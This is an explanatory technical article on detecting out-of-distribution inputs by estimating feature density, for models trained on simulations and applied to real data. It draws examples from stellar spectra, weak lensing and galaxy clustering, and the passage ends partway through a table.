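# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by feature density when simulation-trained models meet real data

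## Simulation-trained models and unfamiliar real inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not come from the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. It is especially important when a model is trained on simulated data but receives inputs from a real instrument, such as a telescope, a radiation detector or a robot's camera. The model returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything the simulator produced. Feature-density methods convert each simulated example into a list of numbers, called features, and estimate how densely the examples fill the space of those features. They then flag any real input whose features fall where the simulated examples are sparse.

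### Why train on simulations at all

Training needs examples labelled with the right answers, and a simulator supplies these with almost no extra work because the answer is one of its inputs. For example, an astronomer can pick a temperature and compute the spectrum that a star of that temperature would emit. Labelled observations are much slower to collect. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, a review by Ting (2025), contrasts billions of unlabelled observations with a small number of confirmed ones. Confirming an object by its spectrum takes telescope time, and following it up from space costs orders of magnitude more per target. *Enhancing radioisotope identification in gamma spectra via supervised domain adaptation* (Lalor, 2024) notes that real training spectra for identifying radioactive materials are also often too expensive and slow to collect. A simulator also lets its user choose the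 mix of examples, so objects that are one in a million in reality can make up half the training set. It can also generate events that would damage real equipment, such as a robot falling ten thousand times.

The drawback of training on simulations is the simulation-to-real gap, the difference between the data a simulator produces and the data real instruments record. The simulator may omit some physics. For example, one that leaves out dust makes galaxies bluer than dusty real ones with the same stars. The noise may be wrong, as when the simulator adds independent random noise to each pixel but the real camera also records streaks from cosmic rays. A class may be missing, so that an identifier trained on thirty isotopes eventually encounters one outside that set. Or the parameter ranges may be too narrow, as when a walking robot trains on floors with friction coefficients between 0.5 and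 1 and then steps onto wet tile at 0.2.

A missing class or a narrow range is fairly easy to fix once someone notices it, since one can usually rerun the simulator with more isotopes or slipperier floors. Missing physics and wrong noise are harder to fix because the real data may not match any setting of the simulator's parameters, which statisticians call misspecification. In that case, more simulations of the same kind will not help.

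Where some labelled real data exist, one can also train the model further on them, as Lalor does for gamma spectra. But this narrows the gap between simulated and real data only for conditions like those in the labelled data, and it doesn't identify which future inputs fall outside those conditions.

### Why the model's own confidence gives no warning

A classifier usually outputs probabilities over its known classes, and they sum to one. If the thirty-isotope identifier is given a thirty-first isotope, it still has to divide all of the probability among the thirty it knows. Nothing ensures that it will spread the probability evenly, which would at least indicate uncertainty.

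Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, a report on how to interpret what trained networks produce, treats the outputs as estimates of the probability of each class $C_k$ given the input $x$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_j p(x \mid C_j)\,P(C_j).$$

Here $P(C_k)$ is the share of class $k$ in the training data and $p(x \mid C_k)$ is the density of that class at $x$. The denominator $p(x)$ is the overall density of the training data at $x$, which is needed to judge whether $x$ is familiar, but dividing by it removes that information from the outputs. If $p(x \mid C_k)$ is a million times smaller for every class, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the outputs do not change.

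Bishop works through a case with a single input variable $x$ and two classes, each with a Gaussian density of the same width. If the classes are equally common and their densities are centred at $+1$ and $-1$ with standard deviation 1, the probability of the first class is exactly $1/(1+e^{-2x})$.

| Input $x$ | Probability of class 1 | Density $p(x)$ | Log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.242 | −1.4 |
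| 1 | 0.88 | 0.226 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −42.1 |

The classifier is most confident about the input at 10, where training examples would almost never occur. Its training worked correctly, and these probabilities are right if the input belongs to one of the two classes, but the input may belong to neither.

The reject option is an established way to use low confidence. If the largest class probability falls below a threshold, the system makes no decision and can pass the input, such as a medical image, to a human expert. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 would reject the input at 0, where the training data are densest, and accept the input at 10. This is reasonable because the reject option is meant to catch overlap between known classes, not to detect unknown classes.

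Real networks have many more inputs and only approximate these probabilities, so their confidence far from the training data can be high or low. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) note in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* that deep networks can be wrong about OOD images with very high confidence. They also describe the largest class probability as a baseline OOD detector that several later methods build on, so it gives some information about whether an input is OOD, but no guarantee.

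Networks that estimate quantities have the same problem in a different form. In simulation-based inference, a network takes in data $x$ and returns a probability distribution $q(\theta \mid x)$ over the simulator's parameters $\theta$, for instance a star's temperature with an error bar. A common way of training it is to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_i \mid x_i)$$

over $N$ simulated pairs. Only simulated $x_i$ occur in the sum. Away from them nothing ties the output to the truth, and the network extrapolates: the answer depends on how its architecture happens to continue the fit. How that looks varies a lot between models. Ting mentions high-order polynomials, which can pass through every training point and swing wildly elsewhere, and random forests (averages over many decision trees), which cannot leave the range of their training data. The forest is perhaps the more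 treacherous of the two. If its training stars stop at 40,000 kelvin, it will put a star of 60,000 kelvin at 40,000 or below, and a temperature like that looks perfectly reasonable. Nor do the network's error bars help much, since they come out of the same extrapolation.

### From input to action

The density check runs beside the model and leaves its answers alone. It is a chain of steps. An input $x$ arrives, and a function $f$ turns it into features $f(x)$, which may be a few principal components or the activations of a network layer. A density estimate $\hat p$, made beforehand from the features of the training data, gives the density score

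$$s(x) = \log \hat p\big(f(x)\big).$$

One common estimator is kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a smooth bump on every training point and averages the bumps. The detector flags an input if its score $s(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Users must decide beforehand whether to discard a flagged input, send it to a person, switch to a slower method, or extend the simulator. The table above uses $x$ itself as the feature and gives the score in the last column. A threshold of $-10$ flags the input at 10 and passes the other two.

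Why should a cut on density be the right cut? An argument close to one by Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, makes the assumption visible. Smyth's problem was fault monitoring, where some kinds of fault are absent from the training data, and the proposal was to build a density model of the inputs next to the classifier and use Bayes' rule to weigh known against unknown origin. Written out, this is

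$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{known})\,P(\text{known})}{p(x \mid \text{known})\,P(\text{known}) + p(x \mid \text{unknown})\,P(\text{unknown})}.$$

The training data can be used to estimate $p(x \mid \text{known})$, but not $p(x \mid \text{unknown})$, because any unknown inputs that could be described would have been simulated. The simplest assumption is that $p(x \mid \text{unknown})$ is constant over all possible inputs. $P(\text{known} \mid x)$ then depends only on the training density and increases with it, so a threshold on the density is equivalent to a threshold on $P(\text{known} \mid x)$.

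The method depends heavily on that constant. If unfamiliar inputs fall mostly where the training data are dense, they will get high density scores and the detector will miss them. A density that is flat in one set of features is also generally not flat in another (replacing brightness with its logarithm changes it, for example), so choosing the features amounts to guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

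Two numbers describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can reduce both rates but never raise them, so fewer false alarms generally come with more missed OOD inputs. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a survey produces 10,000 spectra, of which 200 are OOD, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 80%. It flags 490 in-distribution spectra and 160 OOD ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct.

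The false-positive rate is easier to measure than recall, because one can run the detector on simulated examples kept out of the density estimate. Measuring recall requires OOD examples, and a collection of those contains only the kinds of input that somebody has already thought of. Strictly, hardly any real input is in-distribution, because simulators are never exact. In practice, the term means that a real input resembles the simulated ones closely enough, and a detector that flags 5% of fresh simulations may well flag more than 5% of such real inputs.

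### Three questions that are easy to run together

The density score bears on one question: is this input unlike the training data? People often want the answer to a different one.

A real data set as a whole can differ from the simulated one even when every single input looks ordinary. Bishop's example is a network that sorts medical images into "normal" and "tumour". Tumours are rare in screening, so whoever builds the training set increases their share artificially. Suppose they make up half of the training images but 1% of the images in use. Each real image may closely resemble some training images, so a density score would not flag it, but the network's outputs would still be badly off. To correct them without retraining or flagging any inputs, one divides each output by the class's share in training, multiplies by its share in use, and rescales so that the results sum to one. An output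 of 0.9 for "tumour" then becomes 0.08.

Or they may want to know whether the model's answer is wrong. The input at 0 in the two-class example is as typical as an input can be, but any answer to it is wrong half the time. An input at 10 is unfamiliar, but if it belongs to class 1, the model's answer is right. Bishop names several things that make a network's predictions uncertain: the distribution of the input data, uncertainty in the network's parameters, and noise in the quantity it predicts. A density score relates to the first of these. Low density is a reason to doubt an answer, but how closely it tracks error must be measured for each model. Here and below, a flagged input is one that the detector marks as unlike the training data, whether or not the model's answer is wrong.

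### Oil pipelines, 1993

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), first presented at a conference in 1993, addressed a problem in the industrial use of neural networks. A company could test a trained network extensively and still have trouble showing that its outputs would stay reliable in routine use, since some inputs might differ from the training data. Bishop proposed measuring novelty with a kernel density estimate (KDE) over the network's 12 inputs, and examined how this measure related to the reliability of the outputs. Erdil and colleagues regard it as the first use of KDE for this purpose.

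The test case was the flow of oil in pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that these pipelines spare an offshore platform the expense of separating the three, but the operator then needs to measure how much of the flow is oil to manage the reservoir and settle accounts when the oil changes hands. The instrument sends gamma rays of two energies through the pipe along several lines. A neural network uses the measurements to estimate the arrangement of the flow and the fractions of oil, water and gas, a method that *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* described in 1993.

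The 1994 network's training data were probably simulated. A well-known data set on the same problem, with the same number of inputs, certainly was. Markus Svensén's 1996 description, preserved in the *Archive of the 3 Phase Oil Data*, calls it synthetic. Each example combines randomly drawn fractions with one of three randomly chosen arrangements (layers, nested rings or an even mixture), though flow in a real pipe isn't limited to these three. If the 1994 network learned from similar data, the first density check of this kind was applied to a simulation-trained model.

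KDE could work on the raw inputs because the data occupy only a small part of the 12-dimensional space. Within each of the three arrangements, only the fractions of water and oil vary (gas is the rest), so the data lie on three curved two-dimensional sheets. Dividing each of the 12 axes into ten intervals would give 10¹² cells for 1,000 training measurements, but dividing the sheets ten ways in each direction gives only some 300 cells, or about three measurements per cell. That is dense enough for an input off the sheets to stand out.

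That advantage disappeared with images and spectra. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a spectrum can have as many. Ting describes points in such spaces as "isolated islands". Spectra do lie near something like a sheet, since a few physical quantities determine most of their shape, but noise pushes every point off the sheet in thousands of directions at once. Two recordings of the same star, with independent noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ numbers, typically lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which is $5\sigma$ for 12 numbers and $77\sigma$ for 3,000. The two recordings then look unrelated unless the bumps are so wide that they blur away the differences one hoped to detect.

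Erdil and colleagues therefore call it infeasible to apply Bishop's method directly to inputs of modern size. They instead estimate density inside the trained network. They average each channel of a layer (one of the many maps of numbers the layer computes) to a single number, estimate a separate one-dimensional density for each channel, and combine the results into one score. The estimate doesn't use classes, so it also works for networks that outline structures in brain scans. In one of their examples, a network trained on scans made with one scanner setting outlines the brain well on that setting but poorly on a scan of the same patient made with another.

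## Choosing the features

A density score can detect only differences that the features preserve. If a real spectrum differs from every simulated one but has the same features as some of them, it gets an ordinary score, and changing the density estimator or threshold won't help. Noise in large inputs makes it hard to use everything, so users tend to keep only some properties of the input. The detector then misses OOD inputs that differ from the simulated ones only in the properties left out.

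| Features | What they keep | What they discard | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Directions in which the data vary most | Directions in which they vary little | The user's choice, often a few to a few dozen |
| Hand-made statistics | Properties that an expert chose to measure | Everything else | A handful to several thousand |
| Activations of the task network | Whatever helps with the task | Much of what does not | The width of the layer, often hundreds |
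| Embedding trained without labels | Most differences between individual inputs | Differences that the training treats as irrelevant | Often hundreds |
| Raw data | Everything | Nothing | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |

### Principal components and hand-made statistics

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the data, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A user who keeps the first $r$ directions, written as the columns of a matrix $W$, gets $r$ features:

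$$z = W^\top (x - \mu).$$

Suppose an effect missing from the simulator adds $\delta$ to the input. The features then move by $W^\top\delta$, which is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to all the kept directions, however large $\delta$ is. In stellar spectra, for instance, most of the variation might be a broad slope that depends on temperature. A narrow line from an element the simulator omits barely overlaps with that slope, so it barely moves the features.

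Adding the length of the remainder, $\lVert x - \mu - Wz \rVert$, as another feature partly fixes this. It responds to anything the kept directions fail to reproduce, but not very sensitively. In a spectrum of 3,000 pixels with independent noise of size $\sigma$, the squared remainder is about $3{,}000\sigma^2$, with a standard deviation of about $77\sigma^2$. A missing line that spans ten pixels has to change each of them by about $4\sigma$ to raise this total by two standard deviations, whereas someone who knew where to look would notice a line half as strong. The white dwarf study, the full example near the end, also uses principal components.

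With hand-made statistics, such as line widths or object counts, a flagged input comes with an explanation, for example that a line is too wide. But these statistics are usually chosen for inference. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide, note that scientists often know which properties of the data their simulator gets wrong, and choose statistics that leave those properties out. This makes sense for estimating parameters, but the resulting statistics are the ones least likely to reveal a simulation-to-real gap.

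Hand-made statistics can still work well if the missing effect changes something they measure. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator of tumour tissue with four hand-made statistics: the numbers of cancer cells and of supporting cells, and the mean and maximum distance from a supporting cell to the nearest cancer cell. The simulator left out tissue death, which is common in the cores of real tumours. When each cell had a 75% chance of being affected by tissue death, the paper's test detected the difference practically every time.

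### Activations of the task network

Using a layer's activations as features requires no extra computation, since the network already produces them. Training shapes these activations to carry information that helps with the task, but does not encourage the network to preserve anything else. The loss of other information is likely to be worst near the output. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) bases its detector on an earlier layer because the last one has learned to separate the known classes. The choice of layer also matters for the robot-grasping network discussed later.

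Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to sort images into airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Nothing in the task required the network to separate cats from dogs, and the features of the two largely overlapped. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the training features in units of their spread in each direction (here with a separate mean for each class). Its AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, was 0.537. This is the chance that the detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

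They also measured how much information the features contained for telling in-distribution images from OOD ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they fitted a simple classifier to the features of both kinds of image, an advantage no real detector has. On the hardest test set, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, even with the largest network's features.

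Real detectors did much worse than that, partly because irrelevant dimensions add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful principal components raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed OOD images to find those components, and 32 components that helped with one OOD collection made the detector worse on others, such as images of textures.

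One paper concludes that using a supervised network's features to detect out-of-distribution inputs is fundamentally misguided. That seems too strong for simulation-trained models. In the paper's tests, the features of large networks contained most of the necessary information, and the difficulty was knowing which directions in feature space to use. People who train on simulations often know roughly what the simulator gets wrong, such as noise or dust, and can favour features that respond to it, though this does not help with effects that nobody suspects.

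### Embeddings trained without labels

A network can convert an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and can learn to do this without labels. *ERGO-ML* (Eisert, Bottrell and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding of galaxy images to estimate how galaxies grew through mergers. Nobody can observe this history directly, but a simulation records it.

Their embedding comes from contrastive learning. The network receives two altered copies of each image and learns to give copies of the same galaxy similar features and copies of different galaxies dissimilar ones. The alterations include reflections, small rotations and shifts, zooming in, and added noise. The network reduces each image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, almost 200,000 numbers, to a list of 256 numbers.

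The alterations used in training determine what the embedding discards. The network learns to give a galaxy image and a noisier copy of it the same features, so those features may barely change if the simulator has the wrong noise level. Eisert and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps their model from fitting the noise in the simulated images. A user who wants to detect a wrong noise level should leave noise out of the alterations.

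### Raw data

Estimating the density of the raw data loses no information, but leaves all the difficulty to the density estimation. Even a perfect estimate would not make a perfect detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable that follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for in-distribution values and at 2 for OOD values. The correct density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although only 2 is likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks values by how far right they lie and reaches 0.92, but choosing it would require knowing that the OOD values lie on the right.

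### What an effect does to the score and to the answer

Suppose, for example, that a simulator produces stars whose temperatures have a mean of 6,000 K and a standard deviation of 1,000 K. Each star has two temperature measurements, one from its colour and one from its absorption lines, with independent errors of 100 K each. The best estimate of the true temperature is very nearly the average of the two, so a well-trained network outputs the average and does not use the difference. Across the simulated stars, the standard deviation is about 1,000 K for the average but only 141 K for the difference.

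The table shows results for a real star of 6,000 K with various effects that the simulator lacks, ignoring measurement errors. The last two columns show how far the density score falls below its maximum for a detector that uses only the average and for one that uses both the average and the difference. The threshold that flags 1% of simulated stars is a drop of 3.3 for the average alone and 4.6 for both.

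| Missing effect | Network's answer | Drop, average alone | Drop, average and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 K | 0 | 0 |
| Colour reads 500 K high, lines 500 K low | 6,000 K | 0 | 25 |
| Dust: colour reads 1,000 K low | 5,500 K | 0.1 | 25 |
| Colour and lines both read 1,000 K low | 5,000 K | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Opposite shifts in colour and lines change only the difference, which the network ignores. A detector that uses the average alone misses these shifts harmlessly, because the answer is still right, while one that also uses the difference would flag them unnecessarily. Dust is the best reason to include the difference, because it puts the answer off by 500 K and the difference seven standard deviations from its usual value, while the average looks ordinary.

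When both measurements read 1,000 K low, the star has exactly the same features as a simulated 5,000 K star. The model's answer is badly wrong, but the detector's score is ordinary whichever of these features it uses. Only another measurement that the effect changes differently, perhaps the brightness of a star at a known distance, could reveal the error.

Schmitt and colleagues found something similar with learned features. Their networks estimated the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian from 100 measurements, a task for which two features are enough. With two features, the test did not detect when the measurements had the wrong spread or when some of them came from another distribution. With four, it detected both. But the four-feature network also made larger errors in the means on such data, while the two-feature network was hardly affected. Features that respond to an effect missing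 from the simulations can also let that effect distort the estimates.

### The same observation inside and outside the simulations

In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in cosmology, where it is especially difficult because there is only one observed universe. They estimate properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains and how strongly that matter clumps, from the positions of over 100,000 galaxies. With a single observation, they can be confident that the simulator is misspecified only if the observation lies outside the range of the simulator's outputs.

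Whether an out-of-distribution input falls outside the simulated features depends on the summary statistic, the function that reduces the data to features. Their illustration shows a plane in which the simulations fill a limited region. An observation can lie outside this region even though each of its two coordinates is within the simulated range. The dusty star is an example. Many simulated stars have a colour temperature of 5,000 K and many have a line temperature of 6,000 K, but practically none has both.

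The argument runs in one direction only. If an observation is outside the simulated range in some set of features, it must also be outside in the full data, since any simulation that matched the full data would match the features too. If it is inside, nothing follows about the full data. (This holds strictly for the range of the simulations. A density score in the full data may still look ordinary, if the noise in thousands of other dimensions drowns the one that matters.)

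One study used 3,677 wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly galaxies cluster on different scales and how those scales interact, and applied principal component analysis to the simulated training set. The real observation lies clearly outside the simulations in the last three components, which are the directions in which the simulations vary least and the first that most users would drop. Earlier analyses of the same galaxies with other statistics had not explicitly found such problems, but their tests may not have been strict enough.

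Pierre and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between informativeness and robustness. A richer statistic gives tighter estimates, but the simulator must reproduce more properties of the real data correctly. To find which coefficients required too much of the simulator, they compared two simulation pipelines that used the same cosmology but identified clumps of dark matter and placed galaxies in them differently. Some coefficients differed between the pipelines by as much as 12 standard deviations. The researchers removed every coefficient that differed by more than one standard deviation, just under half of the total, and the real observation still appeared to be OOD.

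The coefficients on which two simulators disagree are poor features for inference, but they are where a gap between simulation and real data is most likely to show. The detector can therefore use a separate, richer set of features than the model, but it will then flag more inputs that the model handles correctly, such as the star with opposite shifts.

### Compressed features against whole maps

Diao, Dai and Seljak (2025), in *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps*, measured how much is lost through compression in practice, using a known defect in simulations. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter in front of them, and cosmologists use it to map that matter. The defect is that many simulations contain only dark matter. The real universe also contains ordinary matter, which cosmologists call baryonic, and some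 of its gas escapes from clumps of matter when black holes heat it.

The in-distribution test set consisted of 304 maps from dark-matter-only simulations. For the OOD set, Diao and colleagues used 1,024 maps from simulations in which a baryon model had replaced each large clump of dark matter with one that also contained a galaxy and gas. The gas properties were different in each map, but all the maps in both sets had the same cosmology. Each map covered 3.5 by 3.5 degrees with 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers added noise at three levels, corresponding to 30, 50 or 100 observed galaxies per square arcminute, with less noise when there were more galaxies.

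They compared two kinds of compressed features, 112 scattering coefficients, which are hand-designed statistics built from wavelets, and 128 features from a convolutional neural network trained to estimate the cosmological parameters. For both kinds, they estimated the density with a normalising flow, a neural network that maps data reversibly to a simple distribution. For the maps themselves, they used two more recent types of model, a diffusion model and flow matching, which transform the data in many small steps. These models estimated the density of quarter-maps of 64 by 64 pixels, and each map's score was the average over its four quarters.

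| Input to the density estimate | AUROC, 30 galaxies | AUROC, 50 galaxies | AUROC, 100 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 neural-network features | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 112 scattering coefficients | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Whole map, diffusion model | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Whole map, flow matching | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

An AUROC does not give the recall at any particular threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of both groups followed Gaussians of equal width, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate at the highest noise level would find 7% of the baryonic maps with the neural-network features, 22% with the scattering coefficients and 48% with flow matching.

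The neural-network features did little better than guessing, even though they outnumbered the scattering coefficients. Diao and colleagues attribute this to the network being trained only to extract information about the cosmological parameters. They also warn against concluding that a model built on these features is safe from baryonic effects. Gas can change a map in the same way a different cosmology would, which shifts the estimate while the features still look normal.

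The study changed the density estimator along with the input, so it does not quite show that whole maps are always better. An earlier normalising flow that worked on whole maps had an AUROC of roughly 0.65 or somewhat more on this problem, which may be no better than the result with scattering coefficients. Another flow, GLOW, misjudged maps that the researchers had smoothed, halved in amplitude or partly masked, while flow matching identified all of them without error. Raw data therefore seem best if there is a good density estimator and enough simulations to train it. The study had 512 maps from each of 80 simulations.

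The AUROC values are also upper limits in that the test assumed the cosmology was known exactly. But they are low for real surveys, which cover thousands of square degrees. When the researchers combined five maps, covering about 60 square degrees in total, flow matching separated the two groups perfectly.

### Which data should train the features

The density estimate has to describe the simulated training data, but the features can be learned from unlabeled real data, for example with a principal component analysis or an embedding. This often makes the features more sensitive to differences between simulated and real data.

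Principal components show why. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the data contains an effect that adds $\delta$ to the input, independently of everything else. The effect then contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

along its own direction. In simulations that lack it, $p = 0$ and the contribution is zero, so the analysis has no reason to keep that direction. Perhaps less obviously, the contribution is also zero in real data if every real input contains the effect, as with a constant calibration error, because subtracting the mean removes it. In an equal mixture of simulated and real data, $p = 1/2$ and the variance is a quarter of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, the largest value possible. A mixture is therefore the safer choice for effects common to all real data. An effect in only 1% of the inputs contributes about a hundredth of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and may not earn a component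 either way.

Eisert and colleagues trained their embedding on real and simulated galaxies together. An earlier paper in the same series, *ERGO-ML* (2023), reports that simulated and observed images were indistinguishable in such an embedding for roughly 70% or more of the galaxies. This could mean that the simulations are realistic or that the embedding had lost the differences. The 2026 results at least partly favour the first explanation. In an embedding trained on several simulations at once, images from the SIMBA simulation lay considerably further from the real ones than images from the main simulation, IllustrisTNG, so the features did retain some differences between simulated and real galaxies.

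The score used to select individual galaxies was the distance from an image to its eighth-closest neighbour in the other data set, divided by the 95th percentile of eighth-neighbour distances within that data set. Excluding images with a score above 1.2 left 63,403 of 100,946 real galaxies.

Further training can undo the benefit of a joint embedding. Eisert and colleagues improved their merger estimates for simulated galaxies by letting the embedding change, but the network could then learn to depend on peculiarities of the simulation. To prevent this, they continued the contrastive training on both real and simulated images while training the network for the merger estimates.

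Other methods go further and train the network to make real and simulated features overlap. They minimise

$$\text{inference loss} + \lambda \cdot d\big(\text{simulated features}, \text{real features}\big),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of features and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The purpose is to make the model ignore the gap. If the training succeeds, though, the real inputs have ordinary density scores in the new features, whether or not the model's answers have improved.

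Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) show in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* that aligning simulated and real features can make the answers worse. Their networks reconstructed handwritten digits from blurred images. In one test, the "real" digits came from a different collection with narrower margins, so the simulations used the wrong range of true images but the right camera model. Without alignment, the distance between the two sets of features was 0.249 and the reconstruction error was 0.252. With the strongest alignment, the distance fell to zero and the error rose to 0.393. A detector using those aligned features would have found nothing wrong, even though the model's error was at its highest.

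Alignment did help when the mismatch was camera noise. With random black and white pixels added to the real images, one form lowered the error from 0.326 to 0.207. Elsemüller and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the network learns to ignore. Ignoring unmodelled noise is useful, but if the training set made the true image improbable, correcting the answer requires the features that disagree with the simulations.

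After removing the inconsistent coefficients, Pierre and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to bring their observation back inside the simulations. They designed the transformation so that the network could not simply reverse it. If $\lambda$ is too large, the features become nearly constant and the answer falls back on the prior, the distribution of parameters assumed before seeing the data. They therefore chose the smallest value at which ten differently built networks gave similar answers for the observation. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) discusses a penalty of this kind in a test on real radio-propagation data with a misspecified simulator.

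A model with aligned features can still have a detector, but the detector should use features from before the alignment or from a separate network trained without it.

### Checks before training the model

Some gaps between simulated and real data are large enough to find before anyone trains the task network. Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator that predicts how far a ball thrown at a given angle will fly. It models only a weak tailwind and forward throws. A strong gust can carry a real ball further than any simulated one, and a backward throw gives a negative distance, which the simulator never produces. The network has to extrapolate for such throws, and Deistler and colleagues warn that its answers can be erratic.

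The simplest check is to draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator, and plot a histogram of each statistic with the real observation marked on it. If the observation falls beyond the end of a histogram, either the simulator or the range of parameters needs to change. This check takes little extra computation because the same simulations can later train the network. But it examines one statistic at a time, so it would miss the dusty star.

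The guide's more thorough check is to compute a density score for the real observation. A score far below those of all the training examples suggests misspecification. Applied to colour and line temperature together, this check would flag the dusty star. For high-dimensional data, the guide also suggests looking for OOD inputs in the features of an embedding network, but if that network is trained jointly with the model, this check can only be run after training. Principal components, hand-made statistics and separately trained embeddings can be used earlier, when the simulator can still be changed without retraining the model.

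## Estimating the density of the training features

Once the features are fixed, the detector needs a way to compute a density score for any new input from the simulated examples. Kernel density estimation (KDE) requires no training, has one adjustable parameter, and works well for a few features. Beyond about ten features, it can need more simulations than most users have, so they use estimators that make stronger assumptions about the data's distribution.

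### Kernel density estimation step by step

Let $z = f(x)$ be the features of a new input, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the features of the $n$ training examples, and $d$ the number of features. With Gaussian bumps of bandwidth $h$, the estimate is

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $\lVert z - z_i\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The factor before the exponential makes each bump integrate to one, so the average of the bumps does too. The next section covers how to set $h$. The computation has four steps:

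1. Compute the features of all training examples. Subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and keep these constants.
2. Store the scaled points. KDE needs no other fitting.
3. For a new input, compute the features, scale them with the stored constants, and work out $a_i = -\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2/(2h^2)$ for every training point.
4. Find the largest of these values, $a_{\max}$, and return the density score

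$$s(x) = a_{\max} + \log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{a_i - a_{\max}} - \log n - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi h^2).$$

The constants in step 3 have to come from the simulations, because subtracting the real data's own mean would hide any error common to all the real inputs.

Step 4 adds the bumps in log space because they can become too small for a computer to represent. Double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-746}$ to zero, so an input more than 39 bandwidths from every training point would get a density of exactly zero and a score of minus infinity. With bumps 0.3 standard deviations wide, that distance is less than 12 standard deviations. A slightly odd star and a dead detector would then get the same score. Factoring out the largest term before summing avoids this.

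The amount of computation per input is proportional to $n \times d$. For 100,000 simulations and 20 features, this requires two million squared differences and 100,000 exponentials, which take an ordinary computer a few milliseconds.

Summing over a random subset of the training points reduces the computation. For a fixed bandwidth, the density from a subset equals the full estimate on average. Erdil and colleagues used 5,000 of their 50,000 training images for their main results and also tried 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000. They concluded that the number mattered little. When the training images were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this held for three of their four collections of OOD photographs. For the fourth, pictures of house numbers, the recall was 77% with 1,000 training images, 81% with 2,000, 94% with 5,000 and 83% with 7,000. The 94% at the size used for the main results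 may be partly luck.

(Papers on image classifiers usually report the share of OOD images that still pass at the threshold where 95% of in-distribution images pass. Subtracting it from 100% gives the recall at a false-positive rate of 5%. All recall figures in this section are of that kind.)

Estimating the density from a random subset of the training examples can leave out rare classes. A class that makes up 0.1% of 50,000 simulations has 50 members, and a random subset of 1,000 misses all of them more than a third of the time. The detector would then flag real members of that class even though the model had trained on it. Sampling each class separately can prevent this, with the kernels weighted to restore each class's original share.

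### Why the scaling of features matters

Changing the units of a feature multiplies the true density by the same constant everywhere, so the same inputs remain the least likely. The ranking from a KDE can change, though, because its kernels have the same width for every feature.

Suppose the simulated stars' temperatures have a standard deviation of 1,000 K, the widths of one of their spectral lines have a standard deviation of 1 ångström, and the two features are independent. With many training stars, a KDE with bandwidth $h$ behaves like a Gaussian whose variance in each feature is $\sigma^2 + h^2$, where $\sigma$ is that feature's standard deviation. The table shows how far the score falls below its maximum for two real stars, first in kelvins and ångströms with $h = 300$, then with both features scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and $h = 0.3$.

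| | Drop, original units | Drop, scaled features |
|---|---|---|
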